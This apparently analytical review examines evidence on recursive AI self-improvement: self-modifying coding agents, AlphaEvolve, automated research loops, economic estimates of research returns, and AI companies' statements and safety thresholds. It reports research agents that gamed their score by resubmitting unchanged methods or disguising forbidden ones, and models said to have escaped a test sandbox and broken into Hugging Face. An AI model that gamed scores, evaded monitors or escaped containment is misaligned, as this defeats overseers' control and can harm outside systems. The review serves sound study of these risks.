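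The obstacle is proving that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool sounds useful, but it might confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup. Whether it helps depends on the details of a language model that nobody can describe in a few axioms.

Blind search is no better. There are about 10^30 possible programs of 100 bits, which is roughly a dozen characters of code. A computer that checked a trillion per second would take 40 billion years to check them all, and useful rewrites are usually much longer than a dozen characters.

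### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing in their *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The system starts with one simple programming agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

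The system ran for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves better tools for editing files, and they learned to try a problem several times and pick the best solution.

The measured gain on Polyglot also depends on which tasks are used for the test. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Some of the apparent gain on the 50 tasks was probably luck, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones.

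A comparison run tells us more about recursion than the scores do. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original agent writing every modification. Gains in that run came early and tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving. This is good evidence that the modified agents were better at making improvements than the original. But the original was deliberately crude, so the comparison doesn't show that each generation was better at this than the one before it.

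Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that programs better will also be better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since self-modification is a programming task, but the agent that programs best may not produce the best descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which therefore rates each agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs.

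In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model stayed frozen, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. A later system, *Hyperagents*, also lets an agent rewrite the instruction that governs how it proposes its successor, as *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) explains. The successor inherits the new instruction, so the method of improvement can evolve too. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act in physical or simulated worlds, found that most of the work it reviewed reached self-improvement, but few systems changed the improvement process itself.

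The frozen model also limits what rewriting can achieve. In STOP, an earlier experiment that *Dalek* (2026) summarises, researchers gave a code-improving program its own code to improve. Average performance rose from round to round when the program used GPT-4 but fell when it used weaker models.

### AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it. Language models propose changes to the code, automated evaluators run and score the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a way to schedule work in Google's data centres that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, and that it improved the best known solutions to about a fifth of more than 50 open mathematical problems.

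AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's language model Gemini, made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, so AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of its own future models.

This is a feedback loop, but a very weak one. Even if every generation cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 generations. At three months per generation, that is about 17 years. Faster training also doesn't make the model a better designer unless developers use the saved time to train it further.

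People still did much of the work. They wrote the problem statement and supplied a starting program. AlphaEvolve also kept its own search procedure fixed, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months refining their goals because they discovered hidden constraints only when they saw what the system produced.

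In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, showed that a much simpler setup could also find improvements. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's AI agent ran 700 experiments in two days on training a small language model. The agent could edit one file, and it had one score to improve and a fixed time for each experiment. It found 20 improvements, which together made training a somewhat larger model 11 per cent faster.

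Critics replied that researchers had used automatic search to tune AI models for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. He seems to be right that his agent is more flexible. The method spread quickly to other software. Willison's *Shopify/liquid* describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant to make the company's template software 53 per cent faster after about 120 experiments.

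Karpathy's agent adjusted a different and much less sophisticated model, as Kahn notes, rather than improving itself. Its 700th experiment may have benefited from the results of the first 699, but the agent's own abilities had not changed. Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to use such loops on their own models, whose training code is far longer than his 630 lines.

### Testing the improver

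*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI, describes the most direct test of recursion so far. It tests AIDE², a system in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. The second agent then works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it raises the second agent's average score on data that agent never sees.

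In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of an agent and kept seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. The rewrites changed how the agent chose which solutions to pursue and made its prompts much shorter, but Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes raised the score.

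AIDE² made successful rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and none in the last 14 steps. The agent from step 47 also outperformed the final agent on two of the four outside benchmarks. This looks more like diminishing returns than acceleration, though seven events are too few to establish a trend.

We wouldn't expect acceleration from this design anyway, because the human-designed agent made all 99 rewrites and the improved agents never helped improve their successors. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each round edits the best agent so far, but by the definition above it is only self-improvement.

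Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an *ignition test*. A copy of the agent from step 47 and the human-designed agent separately rewrote the step-47 agent to improve it, each in three runs of 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780 when the step-47 agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-designed agent did. Runs with the step-47 agent got close to their final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-designed agent, which would be an important difference if it were real. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have been too expensive.

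### Research with a clear score

An automatic score guided all of these systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much progress AI agents could make in safety research with such a score. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt and up to 48 hours in total.

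Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of its progress on three to five benchmarks, which favored broad improvement. They measured progress by how much of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be a third. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

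The agents reduced all ten failures, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

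The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers got one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. An experienced researcher who could run 150 experiments would presumably do better. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, so being able to run that many experiments is part of their advantage.

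A score can also be misleading if the agent cheated to get it. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, it tried to imitate the benchmark or disguise a forbidden method. None of the cheating methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might succeed.

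### Research without one

Another study from the same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested whether AI can recognise good safety research before anyone has done it. It gave models 92 pairs of research proposals, asked which proposal in each pair was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts.

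That is about 55 of 92 pairs. Random guessing would get 46 right on average, and between 37 and 55 in about 95 per cent of trials, so the model did barely better than chance.

TASTE is a limited measure of judgement because it records what researchers prefer, and their favourite proposals might fail. Baig and colleagues also kept only judgements in which the researchers felt very confident, which probably raises the human figure. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that the model used little computation and could not search the web.

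*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness with a different method. Six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the study compared with papers published in 2026. The models chose the same topics and methods as the scientists but rarely the same concrete approaches. Originality alone doesn't seem to explain this difference, because experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below the real papers, with the largest gap in expected success. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

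The contrast with Chen and colleagues' agents makes sense, because a clear score removes much of the need for judgement. Only 20 of Karpathy's 700 experiments helped, about 3 per cent, but the loop discarded the rest. Even expert judgement is a poor substitute for a reliable test that is easy to run. Suppose someone has 1,000 ideas, of which 30 are good, and must choose between them without testing any. A judge who is right about each idea 60 per cent of the time would approve 18 good ones and 388 bad ones, so only 4 per cent of the approved ideas would be good. With a judge who is right 77 per cent of the time, the share rises to 9 per cent.

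Many research tasks have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on these tasks AI researchers could produce compelling work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A self-improving system could then keep harmful changes and build on them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores a way to improve agents without task scores, by inspecting different modifications and combining the compatible ones. Without scores, however, the inspection matters more, and TASTE gives little reason to trust current models to judge which research to pursue.

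People also have to decide how to measure improvement. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised, so they had to choose several that tested different aspects of the problem. The agents found better methods than the researchers did, as measured by the benchmarks the researchers had chosen.

### What the experiments have shown

People set the goal in every one of these experiments. The systems differed in what they could change and in whether their gains lasted:

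| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | What scored the result | Later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agents' own code | Language model, rules for choosing parents | Programming benchmarks | Continued over 80 rounds, but tapered off when the original agent did the editing |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people supplied | Its search procedure | Automated evaluators | A 1% cut in its model's training time, with no series of rounds to compare |
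| Karpathy's loop | Training code of a smaller model | The agent | One test score | 20 improvements in 700 experiments, none to the agent |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Language models, the agent that wrote the rewrites | Hidden test data | Less frequent after the first six steps |
| Automated alignment researchers | Training methods and data for another model | The agents | Safety benchmarks | Scores rose until they levelled off or time ran out |

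Ordinary self-improvement is now well established. Programs can rewrite their own code and get better at tasks that weren't used to choose the rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence of recursive self-improvement, since its later agents apparently wrote better modifications than the first agent could. But none of the experiments covered here shows a series of generations in which each is better at making improvements than the last.

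An intelligence explosion also requires the gains to stay large over many generations. Where these experiments allow a comparison, later gains were no larger than earlier ones. Most of the systems changed only the code around a frozen language model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit how much the system can improve, and suggest that a future version might rewrite its own training program and produce a new model.

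Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65 per cent on a test of good behaviour, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. A weaker model had therefore done a useful part of a stronger one's training. But it improved the stronger model's behaviour rather than its skill at research, so the experiment doesn't show that the next round of training would go better.

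Researchers disagree about how soon AI will improve itself without human help. In an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Jeff Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. Clune has since co-founded a company to build it, which gives him both experience of the problem and a reason to be optimistic. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still have to choose which code the AI should improve, and that the main gap is verification. If an AI can't tell whether its latest change was good, the process may stop after one round.

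## Estimates of whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

A self-improving system explodes only if each gain speeds up research more than it makes the next gain harder to find. In Jones's model of research, this depends on λ and β. Several groups have recently tried to estimate them, or at least their ratio, for AI.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The lower λ (lambda) is, the more researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The higher β (beta) is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the team's size is constant, the technology's growth rate falls by 29 per cent with each doubling of the technology.

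When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the returns exponent is 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Here is one case on each side of the line, with a first doubling that takes six months:

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent | 1.3 | 0.7 |
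| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 81% | 123% |
| First four doublings, in months | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2 |
| Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 28 months | 15 years |
| Time to reach infinity in the model | 32 months | Never |

Slowing growth can still be fast at first. In an example from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet AI software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

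### Two quantities called r

Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different things. For Ord, r is the returns exponent, 1 + λ − β. For Eth and Davidson, r is λ/β, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To avoid confusion, I'll call λ/β the *doubling ratio*. The conversion is:

returns exponent = 1 + β × (doubling ratio − 1)

The doubling ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but the same value can imply very different speeds depending on which quantity it measures. With λ = 1, a doubling ratio of 3 means that β is 1/3 and the exponent is 1.67, so each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before. If someone mistook the 3 for an exponent, they would expect each doubling to take a quarter as long as the one before.

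The doubling ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β. Over a period of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort. However, the ratio alone doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be. A ratio of 1.2 could mean λ = 1 and β = 0.83, or λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25. If efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in six months, the model reaches infinity after about 4 years in the first case and 14 in the second.

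### Evidence from chips

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. Thorstad reports that they found research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because the industry kept putting more labour and capital into research.

If chips doubled in density every two years, they doubled 21.5 times over those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or 4.2 doublings. This gives a doubling ratio of about 5, meaning that density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought's estimate for computing hardware is also about 5. With a ratio this high, an explosion is not ruled out by the fact that ideas became much harder to find. But an explosion would require the better chips to supply the additional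 research effort themselves. For most of the period they couldn't, because people did the research and much of the spending went on equipment.

### Evidence from software

A loop could close soonest in software, since AI can write and test code without building anything. Eth and Davidson compared how fast various algorithms had become more efficient with how fast the number of people working on them had grown. Using analyses by Epoch AI, they report doubling ratios of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the use of data in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, they divided an efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of 7 per cent a year in programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4, though they don't put much trust in that figure.

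They then raised the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply one another, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which gave a best guess between 1 and 4. Finally, they cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress took place while computing power was growing, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. Each adjustment is a judgement, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate across the threshold for continued acceleration.

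Later estimates also cluster around 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several older ones. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from computer vision and adjusted for other kinds of progress, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied vision and language models.

| Evidence | Doubling ratio | Range |
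|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running language models, pooled with training data (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. It covers the most relevant technology, but it's a single estimate from a field with poor data.

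Tadepalli also argues that an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency is the work that AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The standard model doesn't make this distinction, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

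Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the 1 required, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is weaker than capability in 80 per cent of simulations. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

Most of the uncertainty comes from one input, how fast AI becomes more efficient. The least favourable figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 depended on training at larger scale. That factor amounts to a gain of about 9 per cent a year. Combined with Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff, it gives a doubling ratio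 of only 0.1. Measuring efficiency by the falling price of running models of a fixed ability, after allowing for better hardware, gives a ratio of about 1.4.

The figure of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic. Innovations that work only at large scale should count for something, because a company that already owns huge data centres can use them. It is unclear how many more of these innovations the company could find without adding chips.

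### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, approach the question from the other end and ask how much each improvement in AI currently helps researchers. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. AI efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the doubling ratio is about 1.
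2. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points.
3. To sustain the loop, those 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by about 2.7. That works out at roughly 15 per cent per point.
4. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, the index rose by about 16 points, and engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That is 9 per cent per point.

By this estimate the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, even with gains that the engineers probably overstated. To gain 15 per cent per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think that recent points have raised productivity more than earlier ones. Their result is compatible with Tadepalli's, because a loop that is too weak today can still pass the threshold later, as AI takes over more of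 the work.

### The software, chip technology and chip production loops

AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips or by building more of them. Forethought gives rough estimates for each of the three loops:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | A trillion-fold |
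| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* concludes that progress as a whole is more likely to accelerate than any one feedback loop. Software is the fastest loop but the least likely to keep accelerating, because it runs into diminishing returns. Production is more likely to, since twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, as long as the raw materials last. The estimated chance of acceleration rises to about 75 per cent when software and chip technology improve together, and to 90 per cent when production expands as well. These percentages are informed guesses, and they leave out regulation and war.

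Estimates of how much software can improve are even more speculative. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses while learning. Closing that gap accounts for five of the twelve factors of ten in a trillion-fold gain, and the other seven would take AI beyond the brain's efficiency. The full gain requires about 40 doublings, which would take ten years at the recent pace of one every three months, or less than six weeks at about one a day, the fastest pace Forethought considers theoretically possible.

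The time it takes to train each new AI system is an obstacle to this kind of acceleration. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train a system on ten times as much effective computing power. This would work for a while, but Eth and Davidson accept that training may not keep getting shorter.

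Feedback loops that are each too weak to keep research accelerating may be strong enough in combination. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network in which progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the different channels add up. A software channel with a strength of 0.7 would not sustain acceleration by itself, but another 0.4 from spending on chips and data would bring the total above the required threshold of 1. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

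That simulation starts from the full automation of software research, so it can't be used to estimate whether or when that will happen. The spending channel also depends on local politics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that residents' opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether a shortage of computing power stops the software loop

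AI researchers test ideas mainly by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A software explosion would multiply the number of researchers without adding any chips for them to use.

Whether that matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this with two models and got opposite answers. In the main model, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, so a company with more researchers could manage with fewer experiments. In the other model, which accounts for how frontier experiments keep getting larger, they hardly substitute. Ten times as many researchers would achieve little more than the original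 team, because they would have to share the same chips.

The argument for a halt is that researchers with a fixed stock of chips will eventually run out of gains they can use if most gains from better algorithms appear only in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing.

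The best reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run, stop unpromising runs early, and concentrate on methods that need little training, such as better prompts and tools. Cunningham and colleagues add another possible explanation for Gundlach's result. Developers may have found improvements that work at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up, and might look for different ones if they could no longer get more chips.

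Running experiments with less computing power only partly resolves the objection. Better software reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, but some tests still require a full-sized training run. On the other hand, if the supply of chips were fixed, the largest runs would also stop growing, so researchers could do as many full-sized tests as before. All the acceleration would then have to come from planning those tests better and learning more from them. That seems enough for one large speed-up, but less likely to produce one after another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that training data might also run short.

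Even with unlimited chips, λ might not stay constant. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to try one change before they can plan the next. AI researchers face the same problem when one experiment depends on the result of another. If methods for dividing up the work improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If those methods improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they improve too slowly, growth may speed up once and then stay exponential.

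Past data can't resolve these disputes, because the possible causes grew together and the totals don't show which of them produced the result. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research staff, computing power for experiments and the efficiency of algorithms all roughly tripled each year. Experiments could separate the causes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem for a fixed time to see when additional agents stop helping.

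### The sceptics' objections

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself until it is far beyond human intelligence:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be cut to nothing and the rest can't be cut at all, the program becomes at most ten times as fast.
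4. Growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear progress in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting.

The second reason is true, but every model in this section already includes it as β. Thorstad warns that even mildly diminishing returns become severe when they compound over many rounds. The number of AI researchers also compounds, so the outcome depends on which effect compounds faster. Looking at only one of them can be misleading, as the chip data show.

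The limit set by bottlenecks depends on whether the tenth of research work that still needs people shrinks. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete automates about 60 per cent of that remaining work. One doubling would cut a tenth to 4 per cent and raise the maximum speed-up in Thorstad's example from 10 times to 25 times. This assumes that long research tasks resemble the software tasks used to measure AI, and some probably don't. Physical limits will eventually stop any explosion, but the fourth reason leaves open whether they will do so just above the human level or far beyond it.

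The fifth reason has held up worst. Thorstad wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that kept growing exponentially. By METR's measure, which Tadepalli uses, the length of the tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. The computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. Better software accounts for some of the progress, and task length measures reliability more than intelligence, but the growth is clearly faster than the linear growth Thorstad described.

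The computer scientist Toby Walsh made several similar objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He also argued that faster thinking isn't the same as smarter thinking, that nothing special happens at the human level, that skill at a task differs from skill at improving intelligence, and that some problems are too complex for any computer. Yampolskiy reviewed the objections in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) and reached a similar conclusion, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. His main answer to the objection about limits was that a machine could be subject to them and still far surpass people.

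Walsh seems to be right that the human level isn't a special threshold, but the newer models don't depend on one. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over research gradually and people always keep some share of it. Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving intelligence has held up only in part. AI agents have since devised better training methods than experienced researchers, at least where a clear score guided them, though AI is still poor at judging which research is worth doing. As for complexity, an AI can design a better AI without finding the best possible design. Yampolskiy's answer about limits is reasonable, but it shows only that a machine could far surpass people, not that it would do so quickly.

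Thorstad's first reason is the hardest to answer. He criticises Chalmers for inferring lasting growth from one moment in the history of computing, and the same criticism applies to every doubling ratio in this section, because each was measured over a few years or decades when people did most of the research. Eth and Davidson accept that the ratio must fall to zero as software approaches its limits, but they don't know how soon it will drop below 1. The scenarios that Forethought finds fairly plausible include a software explosion that slows after a thousandfold gain. By Forethought's own conversion, that gain is about one more jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

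## Evidence from AI companies and surveys on whether an explosion has begun

By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at some of the companies that build them, so people could look for an intelligence explosion in company records instead of inferring one from older trends. Several heads of AI companies had also said by then that a singularity was under way or close, though they did not all mean the same thing by the term.

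### What the executives said

| Date | Speaker | Words | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Self-improving technology, arriving gradually |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic, on recursive self-improvement | "We are not there yet" | AI that builds its successor without people |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Not defined |
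| Summer 2026 | Elon Musk | "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity" | Superhuman intelligence, at some tasks |
| By August 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "standing in the foothills of the singularity" | A change that mostly lies ahead |

Altman (2025) claims in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff has started and that we are past the event horizon. He still predicts AI that finds novel insights in 2026, useful robots perhaps in 2027, and people who still swim in lakes in the 2030s, although an event horizon suggests a future that nobody can foresee. His evidence for the takeoff is that researchers already use AI to build better AI. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from a system that rewrites its own code autonomously. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon*, read the essay the same way when it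 came out.

Altman also writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit", along an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks this way from every point on it, so its shape is no reason to date the singularity to 2025 or 2026.

His statement of July 2026 came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who replied that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson is right that the breach is poor evidence, though perhaps for a different reason. It shows that the models were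 skilled at hacking and that containment was weak, but not whether AI is producing better AI. An explosion under complete human control would still be an explosion, and Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile.

Musk's version is very easy to meet, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Taken literally, that is a weaker claim than Altman's, because an exponential grows at a constant percentage rate. All of these men run companies that gain customers and investors when people believe AI is about to transform the world. They may be right, but their statements add little evidence to the records.

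Anthropic published some of its records in *When AI builds itself*, which Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) covered on 4 June. Anthropic considers an AI capable of recursive self-improvement if it can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people choose the direction, or AI builds its successors alone. It thinks we are heading toward the second.

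Others in the industry apply the same term to much less. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as writing that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (March 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as calling RSI in the broadest sense "a present phenomenon". Anthropic's published account gives the opposite answer, but it and Hubinger could agree on all the facts and differ only in how they use the term.

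### The companies' own thresholds

The companies' safety frameworks are more precise than their executives, because a company has to know when a threshold obliges it to act. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets it when two things hold:

1. Its AI is improving, or the company expects it to improve, twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
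2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic had not declared this threshold met by early November 2026, but it had come very close. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. In a private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

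METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic later said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

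The other two leading companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a lower level for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its higher level requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that substantially accelerates progress beyond historical rates, without specifying by how much, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

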